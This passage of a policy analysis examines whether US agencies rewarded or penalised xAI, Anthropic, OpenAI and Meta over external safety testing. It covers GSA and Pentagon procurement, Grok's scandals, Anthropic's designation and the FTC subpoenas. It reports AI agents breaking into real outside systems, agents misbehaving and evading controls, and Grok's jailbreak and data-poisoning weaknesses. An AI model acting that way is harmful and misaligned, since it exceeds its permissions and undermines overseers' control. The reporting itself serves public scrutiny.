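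Outside testing before release might not have prevented the delay. Someone had apparently added a line to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims. A developer can change the system prompt at any time, including after outside testing ends.

In February 2026, xAI signed an agreement to let the military use Grok in classified systems, where Anthropic's Claude had been the only model available, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). The Pentagon needed a possible replacement because Anthropic would not allow "all lawful" uses of Claude, and xAI accepted that standard. xAI's main advantage was its willingness to drop restrictions, which is unrelated to safety testing. The Pentagon later signed classified deals with seven companies, including xAI,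 OpenAI and Google, according to a headline in Feedbagel's *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems*.

The largest rollout came on 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the platform. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described both products as special versions for military needs. The platform had opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, and officials said then that Grok would follow soon. The wait of more than eight months does not appear to have been a penalty for xAI, since OpenAI waited just as long despite far more outside testing.

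### The checks Grok had to pass

GSA tested Grok before the OneGov deal. Its chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, described the method in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. GSA first runs a model with no system prompt to see how it behaves in a neutral state, then with a normal system prompt, and finally with a "negative" one. Staff measure performance, resistance to attack and capacity to produce hate speech, and a safety board decides whether the model family meets its standards. This method made sense for Grok in particular, because a system prompt had apparently triggered its July posts.

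For Grok 3 and Grok 4, the team also tried to reproduce the posts and find their root cause. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency's data office had then judged Grok 4 usable within the safety team's guidelines, and that testing would continue. GSA has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether Grok 4 passed easily or barely.

The testers did not work for xAI, but they examined models that were already on sale. Whitman said that GSA could study Grok 3 because Microsoft offered it on its Azure cloud. The exercise was therefore a buyer's acceptance test, though it covered some of the same ground as an outside safety test. GSA staffs its AI safety team from its own offices, including human resources and finance, according to its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan*. Such a team can judge whether a chatbot is fit for office work, but is less likely to have the expertise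 to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services that agencies use. The OneGov deal made Grok cheap but did not by itself clear it for widespread use, a limit FedScoop had also noted in the earlier deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 xAI applied for FedRAMP's High level, meant for the most sensitive unclassified work, with the Department of Agriculture as its sponsor. According to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*, xAI must meet more than 400 security requirements and undergo a third-party assessment, which could take a couple of years.

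FedRAMP therefore does require an independent examiner, but the examiner checks matters such as who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how the company handles a break-in. A service could pass even if its model readily gave instructions for growing a virus. FedRAMP's faster approval route for chatbots does not require safety testing either. Its criteria include business features, separation of customers' data and demand from at least five large agencies (FedRAMP, 2025).

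OpenAI was the first to enter FedRAMP's accelerated process, and OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise had received a Moderate authorisation. As of November 2026, the FedRAMP marketplace entry that matches xAI's bid in date and level still showed no authorisations. OpenAI's lead is a commercial advantage, but under FedRAMP's criteria it depends on security and demand rather than on the safety tests that OpenAI's models had undergone.

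The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend and manage, sets the broader rules. It issued two memoranda in April 2025, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) summarises them as requiring agencies to test a "high-impact" AI system before using it, monitor it, and stop using it if they can't reduce its risks enough. A system is high-impact if it affects matters such as people's rights or safety. The agency is responsible for the testing. M-25-21 also calls for an independent review, but the reviewer can be an agency employee who did not work on the project.

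A third memorandum, M-26-04 from December 2025, implements Trump's order against "woke AI", which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the memorandum, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's tests for bias. The memorandum does not require anyone outside the company to run those tests.

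A developer with no model card would now have trouble meeting the federal rules, whereas in July 2025 the lack of one for Grok 4 did not stop xAI from winning a Pentagon award. xAI published the card on 20 August, while GSA was deciding whether to approve the model, and has published cards for later models too. The prospect of federal sales may have encouraged xAI to disclose its own tests, which it could do without allowing outside testing.

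| Check | Who does it | What it covers | How Grok fared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSA model tests | GSA staff | Performance, bias, hate speech, resistance to attack | Grok 4 approved in September 2025; a later GSA report was critical |
| FedRAMP High | Outside security assessor | Security of the cloud service | In process since April 2026 |
| Pentagon Impact Level 5 | Defense Department | Handling of sensitive unclassified data | Cleared by August 2026 |
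| M-25-21 | The agency using the AI | Risks of high-impact uses | An Energy Department pilot began before its risk review was complete |
| M-26-04 | The agency buying the AI | Vendor's documents on accuracy and neutrality | xAI publishes its own model cards |

The Energy Department's pilot suggests that agencies can, in practice, use an AI system before finishing its testing and impact assessment. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, was using Grok to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. The department's inventory listed both the testing and the impact assessment as still in progress, according to Branch. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the practices for high-impact AI, so the pilot did not necessarily break the rules.

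### Warnings from inside the government

The strongest evidence that weak testing cost xAI federal business comes from before 2025. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue any use of Grok, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). People familiar with the decision told the newspaper that xAI had not done enough red-teaming of its own technology, that Grok's safeguards were weak, that xAI made it hard to trace Grok's training data, and that the model did not follow federal standards for responsible AI.

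This loss comes close to a penalty for avoiding external testing. Officials gave inadequate testing as a reason, and the Pentagon was a valuable customer. But their complaint was about xAI's tests of its own models, and hiring outside testers would not have fixed the safeguards or revealed where the training data came from. In July 2025, six months after Trump took office, the same Pentagon office gave xAI its award of up to $200 million, without any known improvement in outside testing.

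The National Security Agency reviewed several language models in November 2024 and found security problems in Grok that it did not find in others, including Claude. The review is classified, but people familiar with it told The Wall Street Journal that its findings discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. A developer that loses potential users because of a test might conclude that outside testing puts sales at risk.

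GSA staff became more critical of Grok after the OneGov deal. A team there sent senior officials a report on Grok's safety problems. It described a "broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok too often followed unsafe requests when its extra protections were off. According to Futurism, the concerns reached GSA's head, Ed Forst, and included Grok's sycophancy and susceptibility to manipulation. Reviewers also found Grok more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

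The report and the September 2025 approval may both be right. A model can behave acceptably with a careful system prompt and badly without one, and an agency that buys Grok can add its own protections. But the agency needs to know that it must add them, and GSA kept the report internal.

GSA was selling Grok to agencies while keeping it off USAi, its own platform where federal employees try out different models. USAi launched in August 2025 without Grok. Later that year GSA was still holding it back because of continuing safety tests, according to Briefly's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok*. In early 2026 officials told staff to put xAI's logo on the site, but the model remained unavailable, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that safety concerns were the main reason.

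This exclusion lasted longer than the delay to the OneGov deal and may have hurt xAI more, because civil servants who can't try a model are less likely to ask for it. It was still based on what GSA's testers found or feared they would find. Gruenbaum said GSA had followed its established procedures and kept Grok on schedule.

The team of Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. Johnson resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people who spoke to the Journal. The Pentagon's spokesman said the department was excited to have xAI on board. Officials had raised their concerns before the department agreed to use Grok in classified settings, according to the Journal's report as quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot*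 (2026).

Much of this account depends on anonymous sources, some of whom may have opposed the deals for other reasons. But the named officials did not deny that the warnings existed, and Gruenbaum's statement in effect defends the decision to go ahead.

### The sexualised images and what they cost abroad

The second scandal was much larger. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images within days. More than 23,000 of them showed children, according to the estimate Warren (2026) cited in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

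Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January but restored access within weeks, after X promised or introduced tighter restrictions. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, the European Union opened an investigation under its Digital Services Act, and British regulators began inquiries. Branch's *The Case for Suspending Grok’s Federal Deployment* reports that California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images and that Arizona's opened an investigation.

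Nearly all of these authorities acted because the images were illegal or harmful. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks without asking for an outside test, and a perfect testing record would not have protected xAI while Grok was still producing such material. Earlier testing could have warned the company. Ordinary users found the problem with simple requests, so a competent tester would very probably have found it too. But xAI might not have acted on the warning, since Musk had marketed Grok on its willingness to do what other chatbots refused and had invited users to post its most "unhinged" sexual content.

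The European case comes closer to penalising a lack of testing. The European Commission opened it on 26 January, partly to examine whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's new features before launching them in the EU, as the law requires of very large platforms. X could do that assessment itself, so the rule penalises failure to assess risks, regardless of who does the assessment.

The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, which would be about $1.1 billion if regulators counted all of SpaceX's revenue for 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for issues unrelated to Grok's images, namely misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

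In the prospectus for its initial public offering, SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive AI imagery, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It had also set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, some of which might come from complaints about Grok's images, according to Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and the reserve also covers unrelated cases, but these potential losses are still far greater than anything xAI lost in Washington.

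No US agency is on record as pausing its use of Grok over the images. In January, while the scandal was still unfolding, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. FedScoop reported that by April the Departments of Agriculture, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury and the government's personnel office were using Grok to some degree.

### Letters, senators and the case for suspending Grok

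Opponents outside the executive branch had been asking for a halt since the previous summer. House Democrats wrote to GSA in July 2025 about favours to Musk's businesses and compliance with security rules. In August more than 30 advocacy groups asked OMB to keep Grok out of the government, arguing that a chatbot that had praised Hitler could not meet the administration's own order against ideological bias.

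GSA signed the OneGov deal a few weeks later. The groups wrote again, and in their third letter, in February 2026, they added the sexualised images to their case. Public Citizen, the consumer group behind the campaign, also cited the internal warnings in *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*. The classified deal went ahead despite the letters and the internal warnings.

Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's award in September 2025 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). In March 2026 she wrote to Hegseth again, demanding the classified-use agreement and the Pentagon's correspondence with xAI. She asked whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok at all, as she said it typically does with everything else it buys. She also quoted an NBC News report in which a former Pentagon employee said xAI was a late addition to the four contracts and lacked the usual track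 record. She set a deadline of 30 March, but her party controlled neither house of Congress, so she could not compel the Pentagon to produce the documents. The Pentagon put Grok on GenAI.mil five months later.

In the Yale Journal on Regulation's online forum, J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy at Public Citizen, made the fullest legal case for suspending Grok. He relied on OMB's rule that approval of an AI system is never permanent. An agency must review a system again when new evidence shows a serious risk, and must stop using it if it can't reduce the risk. Branch argued that the images were such evidence, and that the government could not call the failure a surprise because experts had warned about Grok's safeguards months before. He concluded that agencies had a duty to suspend Grok until xAI showed that it met basic standards.

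He answered three objections to suspension. He responded to the worry that it would hold back American AI by saying that it would affect one product and need not be permanent. He said it would not be political censorship, because agencies regularly drop suppliers that perform badly. He also said that even if every language model has flaws, an agency must still judge the system in front of it.

Branch's proposal would have penalized developers, at least in part, for avoiding external safety testing. Branch cited the lack of "transparent, independently verifiable safety testing" as a reason for suspension, and a company in xAI's position could have ended the suspension by providing convincing evidence of safety, most obviously through an outside test.

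The argument shows more clearly that agencies may act than that they must. OMB's strictest requirements apply to high-impact uses, and each agency largely decides which uses qualify. Summarising documents probably doesn't, even at a nuclear laboratory. OMB's memoranda also give outsiders no right to sue an agency that ignores them. The worst images came from a public image editor on X, not the text assistant that most agencies bought, though GSA's finding about unsafe compliance suggests the two products may share a weakness.

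The order on ideological bias, which requires models to be truthful and neutral, has a similar problem. A commentary published by Tech Policy Press argued that Grok failed this requirement in nearly every respect. But the administration that wrote the requirement also decides who meets it.

### Few agencies chose Grok

xAI had permission to sell to the government but gained few users in civilian agencies. Grok was a flop in Washington, according to seven federal employees and three contracting experts interviewed for Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026). Its reporters, Satter and Alper, also reviewed the 2025 inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. Of the more than 400 entries that named a vendor, only three involved xAI or Grok, while 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models.

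This looks like a market penalty, and it could cost xAI more than GSA's brief delay. At list price, xAI would forgo $36 million a year in sales for every 100,000 federal workers who use a rival. However, the inventories cover 2025, and agencies could not buy Grok through OneGov until late September of that year. OpenAI had a long head start, partly because its models were available through Microsoft, which already supplied most agencies.

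Grok's quality probably explains some of the rest. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the Journal that Grok and Claude were not equal in the abilities the military cares about. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that Grok's biased answers could put agencies off, and that the technologists she talks to mostly use ChatGPT and Claude. Neither mentioned a lack of outside testing.

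Limited testing may have affected xAI's government contracts indirectly, through its reputation. A company that tests little is more likely to release a model that embarrasses it, and cautious officials then avoid the model. In that case, the penalty was for the consequences of poor safety work. A well-tested model that misbehaved as badly would face the same penalty, and xAI could have avoided it by doing the same safety work internally.

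Investors seem to have been more forgiving. When GSA signed its deal, two months after the antisemitic posts, xAI had just raised more than $10 billion at a $200 billion valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

### The government's reasons, and xAI's agreement with CAISI

The government had good reasons to buy from xAI. GSA had tested the model, and an agency could judge Grok for itself over 18 months for 42 cents. Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* described OneGov as a way to use the whole government's buying power. Buying from several suppliers also gives agencies a fallback. *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that Gruenbaum said he liked "market tension" between AI companies because each new feature pushes the others to match it. Pentagon officials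 gave Vincent a similar reason for putting several models on GenAI.mil, and they had recently seen the danger of relying on one company when the department's relations with Anthropic collapsed.

Officials found Grok good at playing an adversary in war games, according to The Wall Street Journal. Its loose safeguards may have helped, because a model that refuses to reason like an enemy is of little use in that role.

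Price is a weak reason to choose Grok, because OpenAI and Anthropic were charging only $1 a year and an agency would have saved less than a dollar a year. Having several suppliers is a better reason, but it would justify buying from any capable developer and gives none of them an incentive to submit to outside tests.

xAI's agreement with CAISI, announced on 5 May 2026, gave the government something that GSA's tests could not, which was a chance to find problems before the public had the model. NIST added that evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests, and that a task force of national security experts from different agencies gives regular feedback. A Pentagon official might therefore learn about weaknesses in Grok that xAI never publishes.

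NIST did not say why xAI signed the agreement. xAI probably did not need it to sell to the government, because it already had its Pentagon award, its OneGov deal and its agreement on classified use, and the Pentagon had promised it a place on GenAI.mil the previous December. None of the announcements of these deals made CAISI testing a condition.

xAI may have wanted to protect business that it already had or hoped to win. It had applied for FedRAMP's High level less than a month before, and Warren was asking in public whether anyone had tested Grok. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public and had just warned investors about Grok's legal troubles. An agreement with CAISI would help to reassure them, and a voluntary arrangement cost xAI little.

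The evidence best fits the explanation that the government pushed xAI to sign with CAISI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed at the same time, although neither had faced a scandal like Grok's. Four weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order under which the government uses classified tests to identify models with advanced hacking abilities, so the companies may have known that federal testing was coming. xAI also signed the White House accord that September, a voluntary pledge by six companies on internal controls and outside audits. If xAI had refused CAISI in May, it and Meta would have been the only major American developers outside federal testing, while xAI's parent company was seeking investors and the Pentagon was preparing to give Grok to 3 million people.

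## Anthropic and OpenAI, which are tested and still bear penalties

Outsiders have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, so a lack of external testing can't explain the penalties these companies have faced from the US government. In 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Commerce Department forced the company to switch off its two newest models, and consumer protection officials subpoenaed both companies over safety incidents. Anthropic stood to lose far more from federal action than xAI ever lost. A large loss is therefore poor evidence that a company was penalized for avoiding tests, though there may still be a small penalty for doing so.

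### How the Pentagon came to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk

Until early 2026, Anthropic was a favoured government supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic an award of up to $200 million, the same maximum as xAI's.

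Anthropic's terms for the military barred two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human making the decision. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. He wrote that the limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail.

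On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier through which someone might tamper with government systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both dangerous and essential.

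Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order to federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page justification. He argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, questioned how the military had used Claude, and aired the dispute in the press. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

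Michael worried that a new version of Claude could contain hidden biases, but he did not complain of too little safety testing. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before the military uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. They are a buyer's acceptance tests, but they bear directly on Michael's worry, and the government's record included no explanation of why they would miss hidden biases.

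As the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the military. Outsiders had tested both companies' models, so testing can't explain why Anthropic lost business while OpenAI gained it. xAI, which had much less testing on record, had accepted "all lawful uses" and kept its military contracts.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. GSA removed Claude from USAi, and the Treasury and other departments cut off access within days.

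The billions in losses are Anthropic's own forecast, made in a lawsuit where a high figure helped its case. The forecast also assumed that all the restrictions would stand, but a judge suspended them on 26 March. In April, a second court declined to suspend a related designation, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But even if Anthropic overstated a $2 billion loss tenfold, it would still lose $200 million, the maximum value of xAI's entire Pentagon award.

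Anthropic's loss was large partly because it had so much government business. DeepSeek had almost none, so it could lose very little when agencies banned it.

### Two courts, two explanations

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | Procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
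| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion upheld, 2–1 |
| Cause, in the judges' view | Anthropic's public criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

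In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She noted that the Pentagon had not treated the two limits as a security risk in the two years they had been in place. By then the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

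The law at issue in Washington was the one the Department of Homeland Security later used against DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law covers a supplier who may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs, whatever the supplier's motives. The majority thought this covered Anthropic because it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version.

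On this reading, a good test record does little to protect a developer. A test covers one version of a model, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". At the May hearing he stressed that "the model is unpredictable", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). That is a good reason to test every new version, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought from Anthropic's rivals.

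Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" required deliberate deception and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her warning matters for safety testing, which is partly meant to find out what a model should not be used for. If a developer can lose its government business by writing limits based on those findings into a contract, it has less reason to look for problems. Anthropic's case is only a partial example, because the company also defended its limits as a matter of values.

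As of mid-November 2026, the Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin had ruled that the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies acted unlawfully when they dropped Claude on Trump's instruction, though her ruling does not require anyone to buy it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected them to agree, because the court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

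### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. To block only foreign nationals, a company must know each user's nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and kept its older models available.

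The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Anthropic described it as an export control based on national security powers and said officials were concerned about reported jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter gave no details of the jailbreak technique, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026).

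Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. The company had an interest in this argument, but the government's own tests support it. A common jailbreak sometimes worked even on the American models CAISI tested in 2025, so a rule against any working jailbreak could have kept them off the market too.

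A lack of outside testing did not prompt the order, but test results may have contributed, since someone had to find or report the jailbreak. No public document connects the order to CAISI's testing, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and had an agreement with Anthropic. If an official tester found the jailbreak, Anthropic was penalized because it had allowed testing, and a more secretive developer might have avoided the order. If a user or competitor found it, Anthropic's record of outside testing was not enough to reassure the department.

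The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had been unable to offer its best models to foreign customers for 18 days, about 5% of a year. It may have lost further sales if customers began to worry that a model they depended on could suddenly become unavailable. More testing would not reliably prevent a repeat, because no test can rule out every jailbreak.

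### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law, including the ban on deceptive business practices. On 30 September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of "previously undisclosed" security incidents. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) first reported that on 14 October the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands. These are a type of subpoena used to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit.

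The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are each more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It has made no finding against either company.

The companies had disclosed many such incidents themselves. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

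Testing and disclosure seem to create evidence that officials then use against the company that disclosed it. Anthropic's four cases support a stronger version of this claim, because the tests led to the break-ins. A developer that never tested its models' hacking skills would have had no such incidents to report.

Disclosure also gives the FTC more evidence of possible deception. Officials can compare what a company told its customers with what it knew, and long published system cards and careful test records document both in detail. The FTC also plans to send demands to third-party AI organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. If those organisations include testing firms, developers may hesitate to give outside testers access, because the government could later obtain the testers' notes.

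The reply is that the companies are in trouble because of the incidents themselves. A break-in harms its victim whether or not the developer publishes a report, and staying silent can make matters worse. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Similarly, regulators in several countries pursued xAI over Grok's sexualised images without waiting for the company to disclose anything, because the images were already widespread on X.

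This reply is convincing for incidents that outsiders can see, but weaker for those that only the developer knows about, such as an agent that tries to get around controls on the company's own network. Suppose disclosing such an incident would cost a developer $10 million in legal fees, but the cost would be $40 million if someone else exposed it later. Silence is then cheaper on average if the chance of exposure is below 25%. If regulators raised the cost of being exposed to $100 million, silence would be cheaper only if the chance was below 10%. They could get a similar effect by being more lenient with companies that come forward.

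The evidence doesn't show that the FTC singled out companies for being open. OpenAI and Anthropic are also among the largest and best-known AI developers, which makes them natural first targets. The FTC had already confirmed that its investigation covered other AI companies. Later in October, it said that people at some of them had received demands for testimony, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). But openness did not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the investigation, and another developer could reasonably conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

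### The request to keep new models from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, which made some outside testing harder to arrange. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, summarised Politico's report, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg.

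A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that "they're American companies". The security reason makes some sense, because a model that is very good at hacking may find flaws in government networks, and the government would want to fix them before more people have access. But the British institute is a small and friendly audience compared with the customers who get a model on release day.

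Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give the British institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which it initially offered only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access.

The request concerns the order of testing and does not forbid British tests, but a delay can have the same effect as a ban. If a developer finishes a model four weeks before its planned release and the American review takes three weeks, British testers have one week left. The developer could postpone the release, but that would make outside testing more expensive.

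The public may also learn less, because CAISI had stopped publishing its research by the summer. The two institutes had tested models together before, so the White House could have asked for joint tests instead.

The request also makes it harder to judge developers by their testing records. If a new American model wasn't tested in Britain, the developer may have avoided testing or may have followed the White House's request. A company that sought British testing first would now risk angering its own government.

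### What testing may have gained the two companies

There is only a little evidence that outside testing helped Anthropic or OpenAI. In the California case, Anthropic could point out that the Pentagon and cloud providers examined every new Claude model before the military used it, which undermined the claim that the company might slip in a sabotaged version unnoticed. But Lin wrote that she would have reached the same conclusion without the statement describing those tests, and Anthropic lost the other case.

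Giving officials early access may have helped Anthropic more. In April 2026, about a month after the designation, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before making it available outside the company. It later gave government partners access and spent its own money helping to secure critical software. Amodei met White House officials on 17 April, and Anthropic called the talks productive. According to news reports in the court record, the Office of Management and Budget began preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency started deploying it.

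The government was therefore seeking Anthropic's help while telling two courts that the company was a security risk. Officials probably cared most about Mythos's hacking ability, and an equally capable model from a secretive developer might have interested them too. But they could assess Mythos's abilities before its release only because Anthropic gave them access. This goodwill either did not last or did not reach the Commerce Department, which issued its order on Mythos 5 eight weeks after the White House meeting.

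The effect of testing is even harder to isolate for OpenAI. The company kept its military business, and civilian agencies use its models far more than xAI's, but its head start through Microsoft probably explains much of that lead in civilian use.

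## Meta, the last large US developer outside federal testing, and the accord it then signed

Officials' complaint about Meta was over testing, whereas more outside testing would probably not have kept Anthropic or OpenAI out of trouble with the government. In June 2026 officials urged Meta to let the government examine its models, as its main American rivals had already agreed to do. Meta replied that it hoped to sign an agreement soon, and released two more models in the next six weeks. In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed a White House accord under which companies hire their own auditors and write their own standards.

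### What the June order asks developers to do

The US government has two ways to test a model before release. CAISI does it under agreements with individual developers, and looks at biological and chemical risks as well as hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a separate process that covers only hacking. According to the order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), it works like this:

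1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop classified benchmarks of how good models are at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model reaches the threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
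5. The government and the developer choose the partners together. Early access lets the partners strengthen their own defences before the public has the model.

Developers can decline to take part. The order's section on frontier models states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But agencies can still use their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under what the company described as an export control.

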